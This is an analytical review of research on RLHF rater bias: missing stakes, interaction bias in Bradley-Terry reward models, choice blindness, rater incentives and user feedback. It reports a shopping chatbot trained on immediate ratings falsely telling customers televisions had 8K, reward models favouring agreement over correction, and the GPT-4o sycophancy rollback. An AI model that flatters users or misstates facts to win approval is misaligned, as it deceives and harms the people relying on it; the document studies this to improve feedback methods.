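Not knowing the user can affect ratings in the same way as not having a stake. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had an AI model score the safety of health and financial advice from 1 to 7. When the model saw only the question and the answer, the advice scored about 5, or "safe". When it also saw the profile of a highly vulnerable user, the same advice scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". The model's stake, if any, was the same both times, so the drop came from the added information. The researchers did not compare these scores with human experts' scores, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Human raters who know nothing about the user could also rate advice as safer than it is for that user, and a description of the user might correct this without giving the raters a stake.

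The economic evidence is closest to judgments of value, such as how blunt an answer should be about a weak business plan or how much risk is worth taking for a higher return. These questions have no single correct answer, and someone who could lose their savings may weigh the risk differently from someone who could not. However, most of the evidence concerns prices, which raters rarely have to name. Choices about patience and risk are more like the choices in a request for advice, and experiments on those found either no gap between hypothetical and real choices or conflicting results.

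The economic findings also do not show which way raters would err. People tend to overstate their generosity when it costs them nothing. By analogy, a rater might favour an answer that tells the user to declare a small cash income over one that says nobody will notice. But a rater who will not suffer if the reassurance is false might instead favour the reassuring answer because it sounds kinder.

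Some raters may have no settled preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply decades of survey research to raters and argue that people often give answers without holding an opinion. Hausman makes a similar complaint about contingent valuation. If the argument is right, giving raters a stake in their answers would not give them a settled preference to report.

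### Why comparisons remove some errors and keep others

The fourth premise can be checked with the mathematics of the reward model. Developers usually fit it to comparisons using the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each output a score $r$. The probability that a rater prefers output A to output B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50 percent. Training looks for the scores that best fit the raters' choices. Since only the difference between two scores enters the formula, Shapira and colleagues point out that the data determine the scores only up to an added constant.

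Suppose a user asks whether a mole that has changed shape needs attention. One answer is accurate but unwelcome, and the other is reassuring but wrong. Assume that people who had the mole would score the accurate answer 1.0 and the reassuring one 0.5.

| Raters' judgments | Accurate answer | Reassuring answer | Accurate answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a stake | 1.0 | 0.5 | 62% |
| No stake, both scores 2 higher | 3.0 | 2.5 | 62% |
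| No stake, reassuring answer 1 higher | 1.0 | 1.5 | 38% |

In the second row, raters without a stake like everything more. The comparison completely removes this level bias. In the third row, raters without a stake give a bonus only for reassurance, and this interaction bias reverses the result. Raters may give bonuses to single attributes for other reasons too. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that they may favour longer answers that are no better, or answers that fit their own beliefs.

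Fitzgerald separates the same two errors in economic experiments. Let $Y$ be the outcome, let $D$ equal 1 if a person receives some treatment, and let $S$ equal 1 if the stakes are hypothetical:

$$Y = \alpha + \beta_1 D + \beta_2 S + \beta_3 (D \times S) + \mu$$

The term $\mu$ stands for everything else that affects the outcome. The treatment changes the outcome by $\beta_1$ with real stakes and by $\beta_1 + \beta_3$ with hypothetical stakes, so the interaction bias is $\beta_3$. The level bias is the average effect of hypothetical stakes, which is $\beta_2$ plus $\beta_3$ times the share of people who receive the treatment. An experiment that varies only the stakes cannot separate the two.

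In the mole example, let $Y$ be an answer's score and let $D$ equal 1 for the reassuring answer. Then $\beta_1$ is −0.5, and in the last row of the table $\beta_3$ is 1. Subtracting one answer's score from the other's removes $\beta_2$ but leaves $\beta_3$. A factor of three in stated prices therefore does not imply that a comparison is wrong, and a comparison can be wrong even when there is no gap in average answers.

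### How large interaction bias is

Fitzgerald re-analysed experiments that had varied both a treatment and whether the stakes were real or hypothetical. One was a dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide five euros with another. The money started in either the decider's envelope or the other person's. Hypothetical stakes raised the share that went to the other person by 9.3 percentage points (standard error 2.6), which is the level bias. They also changed the effect of starting with the money in the decider's envelope by −9.5 points (standard error 5.2), which is the interaction bias. The two biases were about the same size and had opposite signs, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the interaction bias runs from about −20 to +1, so it could be close to zero.

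In another experiment, people could buy one of two strawberry yogurts or neither, and some shopped in a virtual-reality supermarket. People were 18 percentage points more likely to buy when the choice was hypothetical (standard error 4). Making the choice hypothetical changed the effect of virtual reality by 5 points (standard error 8), so the data are compatible with no interaction bias and with one as large as the level bias.

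The 18-point gap was in whether people bought a yogurt at all, and a rater who has to choose between two answers doesn't make that kind of decision. Lambert notes that the chosen answer only has to be better than the other one, and both may be wrong. A forced comparison therefore avoids the kind of question on which the yogurt buyers erred most clearly.

Fitzgerald also cites a 2024 study by Campos-Mercade and colleagues in which hypothetical stakes reversed a result. Donation incentives lowered people's stated willingness to get vaccinated but raised actual vaccination. Stated and actual choices were still strongly correlated, so a strong overall correlation does not guarantee that hypothetical choices give the right result for a particular comparison.

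Vossler and colleagues observe that, in the few studies that allow a check, surveys tended to give wrong estimates of levels, such as total willingness to pay or market shares, but their estimates of the value of individual features were about the same as those from real choices. If raters follow this pattern, their comparisons are more trustworthy than the large gaps between stated and real willingness to pay suggest.

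Their own experiment in Quebec fits the pattern poorly, since participants who expected little influence overstated the value of a single feature, the length of the planting. This may be because people who do not expect to pay give too little weight to the price, which is also a feature of each option. Following advice has drawbacks too, such as the time it takes or the risk that it goes wrong. By analogy, raters who will not face those drawbacks may give them too little weight, and asking raters to compare outputs would not remove that error.

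### What training does with a systematic error

Collecting more labels does not remove an interaction bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) shows this for psychological strain among raters, another possible source of error. If a fraction $f$ of labels comes from strained raters, and strain raises their probability of preferring one answer by $\delta$, the overall probability rises by $f\delta$. With $f = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.15$, an even split becomes 53 to 47, and the fitted difference in scores rises from 0 to $\ln(0.53/0.47)$, or about 0.12. More labels make this estimate more precise but do not bring it closer to 0. A lack of stakes would affect nearly all paid raters, so $f$ would be close to 1, and the same $\delta$ would give a split of about 65 to 35 and a difference of about 0.62.

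Training on the scores can enlarge the error. In an idealised form of RLHF, a penalty of strength $\lambda$ keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. If one output scores $\Delta r$ higher than another, training multiplies the odds of the first over the second by $e^{\Delta r/\lambda}$. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, an advantage of 0.12 more than triples the odds. These numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present rater strain as a hypothesis to test.

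Shapira and colleagues found that public reward models often score agreement with the user above correction. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply, and generated 64 responses to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. The agreeing responses had a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several responses to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. Generating more responses to choose from made agreement more common on the questions where agreeing responses had scored higher, and rarer on the others.

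These results support the general mechanism behind the fourth premise, but they do not show that missing stakes are the cause. Raters may favour agreement because it seems supportive or because they share the user's mistake.

### Scores for single outputs

Some developers also have raters score single outputs from 1 to 5 or give them a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These ratings have no built-in protection against level bias. If raters without a stake score everything one point too high, an answer that deserves a 3 gets a 4, and a developer who accepts anything rated 4 or above will accept it. Comparing scores from different groups is also risky. An answer scored by paid raters may look better than one scored by the user who asked for it only because the paid raters were more generous.

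If every score shifts by the same amount, the same output still scores highest, so developers can partly protect against such a shift by comparing outputs that the same raters scored for the same request. Lambert describes one method that pairs the highest-rated output with a lower-rated one. It works less well near the top of the scale, where a generous rater gives both a good answer and an excellent one a 5.

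### Research on raters' own stakes

No published experiment appears to randomise whether raters must live with the outputs they choose, and no paper appears to apply the literature on hypothetical bias to raters, though the field is so large that one could easily go unnoticed. The closest papers use that literature for other purposes. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) cite List and Gallet because language models, like people, may state preferences that differ from their choices. The study had 20 models choose between tasks and then carry out the ones they chose. Kempermann and colleagues cite Murphy and colleagues' meta-analysis as a reason to doubt what people say they would tell a chatbot about themselves.

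An experiment to measure interaction bias in raters would have to vary both what they have at stake and the kind of answer they judge. For example, some participants could choose between accurate and reassuring advice that they then had to follow, while others chose for a stranger. The experiment would need many participants because, as Fitzgerald notes, detecting an interaction half the size of a main effect takes about eight times as many observations as detecting the main effect.

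## What experiments with raters show about outcomes, attention and pay

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests a training method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. Its experiment comes closest to making raters live with the consequences of an AI's advice. People rated the advice, learned how it had turned out and then rated it again.

### Rating advice after the outcome

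The value of shopping advice depends on how the purchase turns out, which a customer who rates the advice straight away has to guess. That guess depends partly on what the chatbot has just told them. A chatbot can therefore get a higher rating either by giving better advice or by making the customer more optimistic, and training on these ratings rewards both.

In simplified notation, the two kinds of feedback are

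$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b_{\text{user}}}[U(s)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b_{\text{world}}}[U(s)]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the world, such as whether a television has 8K resolution, and $U(s)$ is how well things turn out for the customer. The customer's beliefs after the conversation are $b_{\text{user}}$. The beliefs of a separate simulator, which is not given the conversation, are $b_{\text{world}}$.

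Suppose a customer needs 8K resolution and a television has a 10 percent chance of offering it. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. If the chatbot is honest, the customer buys nothing and gets 0. If the chatbot exaggerates and makes the customer 90 percent sure, the customer buys the television and expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so exaggeration scores higher than honesty under foresight feedback. Under hindsight feedback, the same purchase scores 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 on average. Even if a simulator wrongly put the chance at 30 percent, the purchase would score 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4.

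Liang and colleagues stress that the chatbot cannot make the simulator more optimistic, so it gains nothing by exaggerating, even if the simulator makes mistakes. But a simulator that put the chance above 50 percent would still reward the sale, so the method needs a reasonably accurate simulation.

For training, a simulated customer talked to the chatbot and chose one of three products or none. The simulator then revealed whether the product met the customer's requirement, and afterwards an evaluator chose the better of two such conversations. A language model played both the simulator and the evaluator. The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for each of three tasks: shopping, choosing restaurants and choosing online courses.

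They scored true utility as 0 for no purchase and −1 for an unsuitable one. For a suitable purchase, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. When they trained a shopping chatbot on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose but true utility fell below zero. In one example, this chatbot told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when none of the options did. When they trained the chatbot on hindsight feedback instead, satisfaction and true utility both rose, and it correctly said that no option had 8K.

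A language model gave all of this feedback, so the training results concern simulated raters. For the human experiment, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and randomly assigned half to each chatbot. Each person received a product requirement, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Participants rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

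| Chatbot trained on | First rating | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight simulation | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. The second rating fell by more than a point for one chatbot and hardly changed for the other, so asking twice does not by itself explain the drop.

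This experiment tests the effect of missing information, not missing stakes. The researchers chose the requirement, so participants had no need of their own for an 8K television at either rating. Only their knowledge changed between the two. A real customer would have made the same mistake until the television arrived. A stake would have corrected the first rating only if it had led people to check the chatbot's claims. The experiment does not show whether people who know the outcome and have to live with it would rate differently from people who only know it.

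### Answers with no settled opinion behind them

A rater may also have no opinion to report. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for signs of this in two public datasets in which the same person had rated the same or similar material more than once. In one, PRISM, they found 44 cases in which a person's scores for an identical answer to an identical prompt differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated a routine reply to "Hello" three times, scoring it 10, 50 and 100.

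They attributed 25 of the 44 cases to the absence of any opinion and 14 to opinions formed on the spot. One person, for instance, gave a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scores of 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one day and evasive on another. The 44 cases were selected from inconsistent ratings, so the proportions do not describe ratings in general.

In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful prompts were. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of it. Raters who were more inconsistent than the median gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the rest. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6 percent of prompts.

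That figure shows that the choice of raters matters, but it doesn't show that the new verdicts are better. Part of the link between consistency and high harm scores may arise because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

None of this inconsistency is hypothetical bias, because the raters' stakes were the same each time. A stake could still prevent some of the answers that raters make up on the spot, since someone who has to act on advice may think it through and form an opinion. It would not give anyone a real preference about a greeting. A stake could also reduce carelessness, but Ghafouri and colleagues report that raters who pass attention checks are still inconsistent, so more careful reading would probably remove only part of the inconsistency.

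### Failing to notice a swapped choice

Choice blindness is a person's failure to notice that someone has replaced their choice with an option they rejected. In a 2005 experiment by Johansson and colleagues, people chose between photographs of faces and noticed only 13 percent of the swaps at the time. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the test with AI outputs.

Fifty people on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of responses from a public RLHF dataset. After half of the choices, a new page showed one response, described it as the one they had selected and asked them to explain why it was better. For four of the 20 pairs, the page showed the response they had rejected. Participants explicitly objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9 percent, and 39 of the 50 never did.

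Their explanations give a more mixed picture:

- In 42 cases, people defended the swapped response by describing its content.
- In 69 cases, they described the response they had really chosen, although it was no longer on the screen.
- In 71 cases, they wrote something too vague to trace, such as "Good response. I like it".

The 69 cases suggest that many participants had a real reason for their choice and remembered it. Others may have noticed the swap and said nothing, since objecting brought them no benefit. About 40 percent of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, during the task or in a questionnaire afterwards. The detection rate of 9 percent is evidence that raters are not firmly committed to many of their choices. It does not mean that 91 percent of labels are wrong, because in ordinary rating work the platform records the original choice.

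Wu did not vary what participants had at stake. A stake might well raise the detection rate, because a person who will have to follow the chosen advice has a reason to object to the wrong one. In earlier studies, people noticed between a third and a half of swaps involving their moral and political attitudes. This fits the idea, although those studies differed in other ways too. Noticing a swap also doesn't show that a person chose well in the first place.

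Loosely held choices also affect training differently from a bias in one direction. Wu trained reward models after reversing a random share of the labels in their training data. Reversing 10 percent lowered the models' accuracy at predicting people's choices by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses shrank much faster. It halved at about 16 percent of labels reversed for a small model and about 33 percent for a larger one.

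Accuracy holds up because random errors shrink the preferred answer's lead but leave it ahead. If raters prefer one answer 62 percent of the time and 30 percent of labels are reversed at random, that answer still wins 0.62 × 0.7 + 0.38 × 0.3, or about 55 percent of comparisons. An interaction bias, however, can put the worse answer ahead, as in the example of the changing mole. When Wu reversed the 30 percent of pairs with the closest scores, rather than random pairs, the signal almost disappeared. That is worrying if people are also least committed to their choices when the answers are close.

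### Paying for careful answers

Pay is the usual way to make raters more careful. Liu and colleagues propose giving raters a bonus for passing test questions hidden among the ordinary ones. For the test questions, the company can use the pairs on which an existing reward model's predictions are most confident.

When pay jumps at a pass mark, a rater who knows that a long test is precise can save effort by working just hard enough to pass. A longer test therefore helps the company less than it would if raters worked equally hard whatever the rules. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues prove that under this scheme the company's loss from being unable to observe effort shrinks slowly, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$ for $n$ test questions. Going from 10 questions to 100 cuts the loss to a little under a quarter of its original size. If pay instead rises steadily with measured quality,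 the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, so the same increase cuts it to a tenth.

Liu and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 90 people on Prolific each picked the safer response in nine pairs. Two of the nine were test questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. The test questions looked like the others for 45 people, while for the other 45 they included an instruction to select a particular response, a common attention check in surveys.

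With disguised questions, people who passed the test were right on 92.2 percent of the remaining pairs and people who failed were right on 81.1 percent. With visible instructions, the figures were 90.3 and 83.3 percent. Disguised questions seem to identify accurate raters better, though the groups are small enough that chance could explain the difference. Everyone could earn the bonus, so the experiment cannot show whether a bonus makes people more accurate. The remaining pairs had fairly clear answers, unlike many questions of value.

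When no correct answer is known, a company can pay raters based on how their answers relate to other raters' answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists several older methods for doing this. The simplest pays two raters whenever they agree, but if everyone always picks the first response, they all get paid without reading anything.

Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, treat this as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that works out rules under which self-interested people behave as the designer wants. Raters in their model decide how much effort to put into judging the responses and whether to report their judgment truthfully. A payment rule has to reward both effort and truthfulness, because a report is of little use unless it is honest and based on careful judgment. The researchers also want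 the rule to stop raters who have learned nothing about the responses from profiting by agreeing with each other. Their proposal, Acyclic Peer Agreement, is at an early stage, and so far they only hope to prove that it has these properties.

All these schemes give raters a stake in the label but not in the outcome. Pay should therefore reduce carelessness, but it could preserve a bias that comes from having no stake in the outcome. If earlier raters favoured reassurance, a reward model trained on their labels may have the highest confidence on reassuring answers. If that model were then used to choose test questions, new raters would be paid for repeating the preference.

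Giving raters a stake in the outcome can also make their answers less honest. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that raters who care how a model behaves may misreport their preferences to steer it. Suppose a developer averages ten raters' scores for an answer. Nine raters give it 4, and the tenth thinks it deserves 3. If the tenth rater scores it honestly, the average is 3.9, but a score of 1 lowers it to 3.7.

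### Feedback from people who live with the answer

Users already have a stake in many of the answers they rate. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) consider users the best judges of responses to their own questions, but note that nobody pays them to judge carefully. Test questions do not work here because users decide what to ask.

Cai and Li suggest showing users one response from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. If careful people prefer the stronger model with probability $\mu$, a user with attentiveness $\eta$ between 0 and 1 prefers it with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \eta(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2})$. With $\mu$ at 0.7, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 70 percent of the time, and a user who clicks at random picks it 50 percent. The developer then keeps only the labels from attentive users. This rule would mistake a careful user with unusual tastes for a careless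 one.

Timing is a harder problem, because users approve an answer at once and any harm may come later. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with the AI model Claude that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users sent personal messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted sending them. The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, so the higher ratings do not prove that users approved of answers that hurt them.

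An experiment provides stronger evidence that people can approve of AI responses that later affect them badly. In a three-week study reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), people who talked to a sycophantic AI became less satisfied with their real social interactions. When participants could choose between response styles, most preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better.

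Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of one model. When a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the version instructed to prioritize accuracy was right 81.9 percent of the time, compared with 59.6 percent for the standard version and 8.7 percent for an extremely agreeable one. In two studies with about 200 people each, participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they did not rate the agreeable versions above the standard one. Participants discussed set policy topics or wrote set emails, with little at stake, so the studies did not test how people rate advice they depend on.

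In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

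The checks before release had the same problem. OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the positive results. OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It later promised to measure long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment".

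Hypothetical bias is a poor explanation for this episode, because the raters were using the answers themselves. Two better explanations are that users rated the answers before they knew the outcome, and that people enjoy being agreed with. The evidence is limited because OpenAI changed several things at once, called its account an early assessment, and did not report what happened when it removed only the user ratings. Still, the episode counts against the idea that developers could fix human feedback just by collecting it from people with a stake in the answers.

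### Trying the survey corrections on raters

Developers could adapt the three corrections that economists use in surveys. The least expensive is a cheap talk script, which would tell raters that people often choose differently when they will not have to follow the advice, and ask them to choose as if they would. Nobody knows in which direction the lack of stakes biases raters, so a script that named a direction could create a bias instead of removing one. For example, a script that warned against reassuring answers might lead raters to prefer needlessly alarming ones.

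A certainty follow-up would ask raters how sure they are of each choice. In a comparison between two answers, the developer can't count an unsure yes as a no, so they would have to drop the unsure label or give it less weight. This could help with loosely held choices, which is why Wu suggests eliciting confidence. It would help less with an interaction bias, since a rater can be quite certain that the reassuring answer is better. Developers could also borrow an option from survey research and let raters say that they have no opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues note that answers to opinion surveys shift dramatically when people can say "I don't know".

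A consequentiality script would tell raters that their labels will affect the answers many people receive. This is true when a developer uses the labels in training, so the script is easier to defend than one that asks raters to imagine a situation. However, raters who believe the script but do not care about the users have no more reason to choose well than before. Describing the person who will receive the answer might help raters care, but it would also give them information they lacked, so an experiment would have to separate the two effects.

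No published study appears to have tested whether any of these scripts can compensate for raters having no stake in the outcome. The closest work is *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), in which researchers tried to change how people judge pairs of short paths through a simple grid world. They taught some participants to compare the rewards collected along each path, and others to compare how far each path fell short of the best possible one. They also reworded the question to match. Wu cites the work as evidence that simple changes in wording or display shift raters' preferences. But the researchers wanted labels that fit the formula used in training, so they did not test whether instructions bring raters closer to what they would choose if they had to live with the result.
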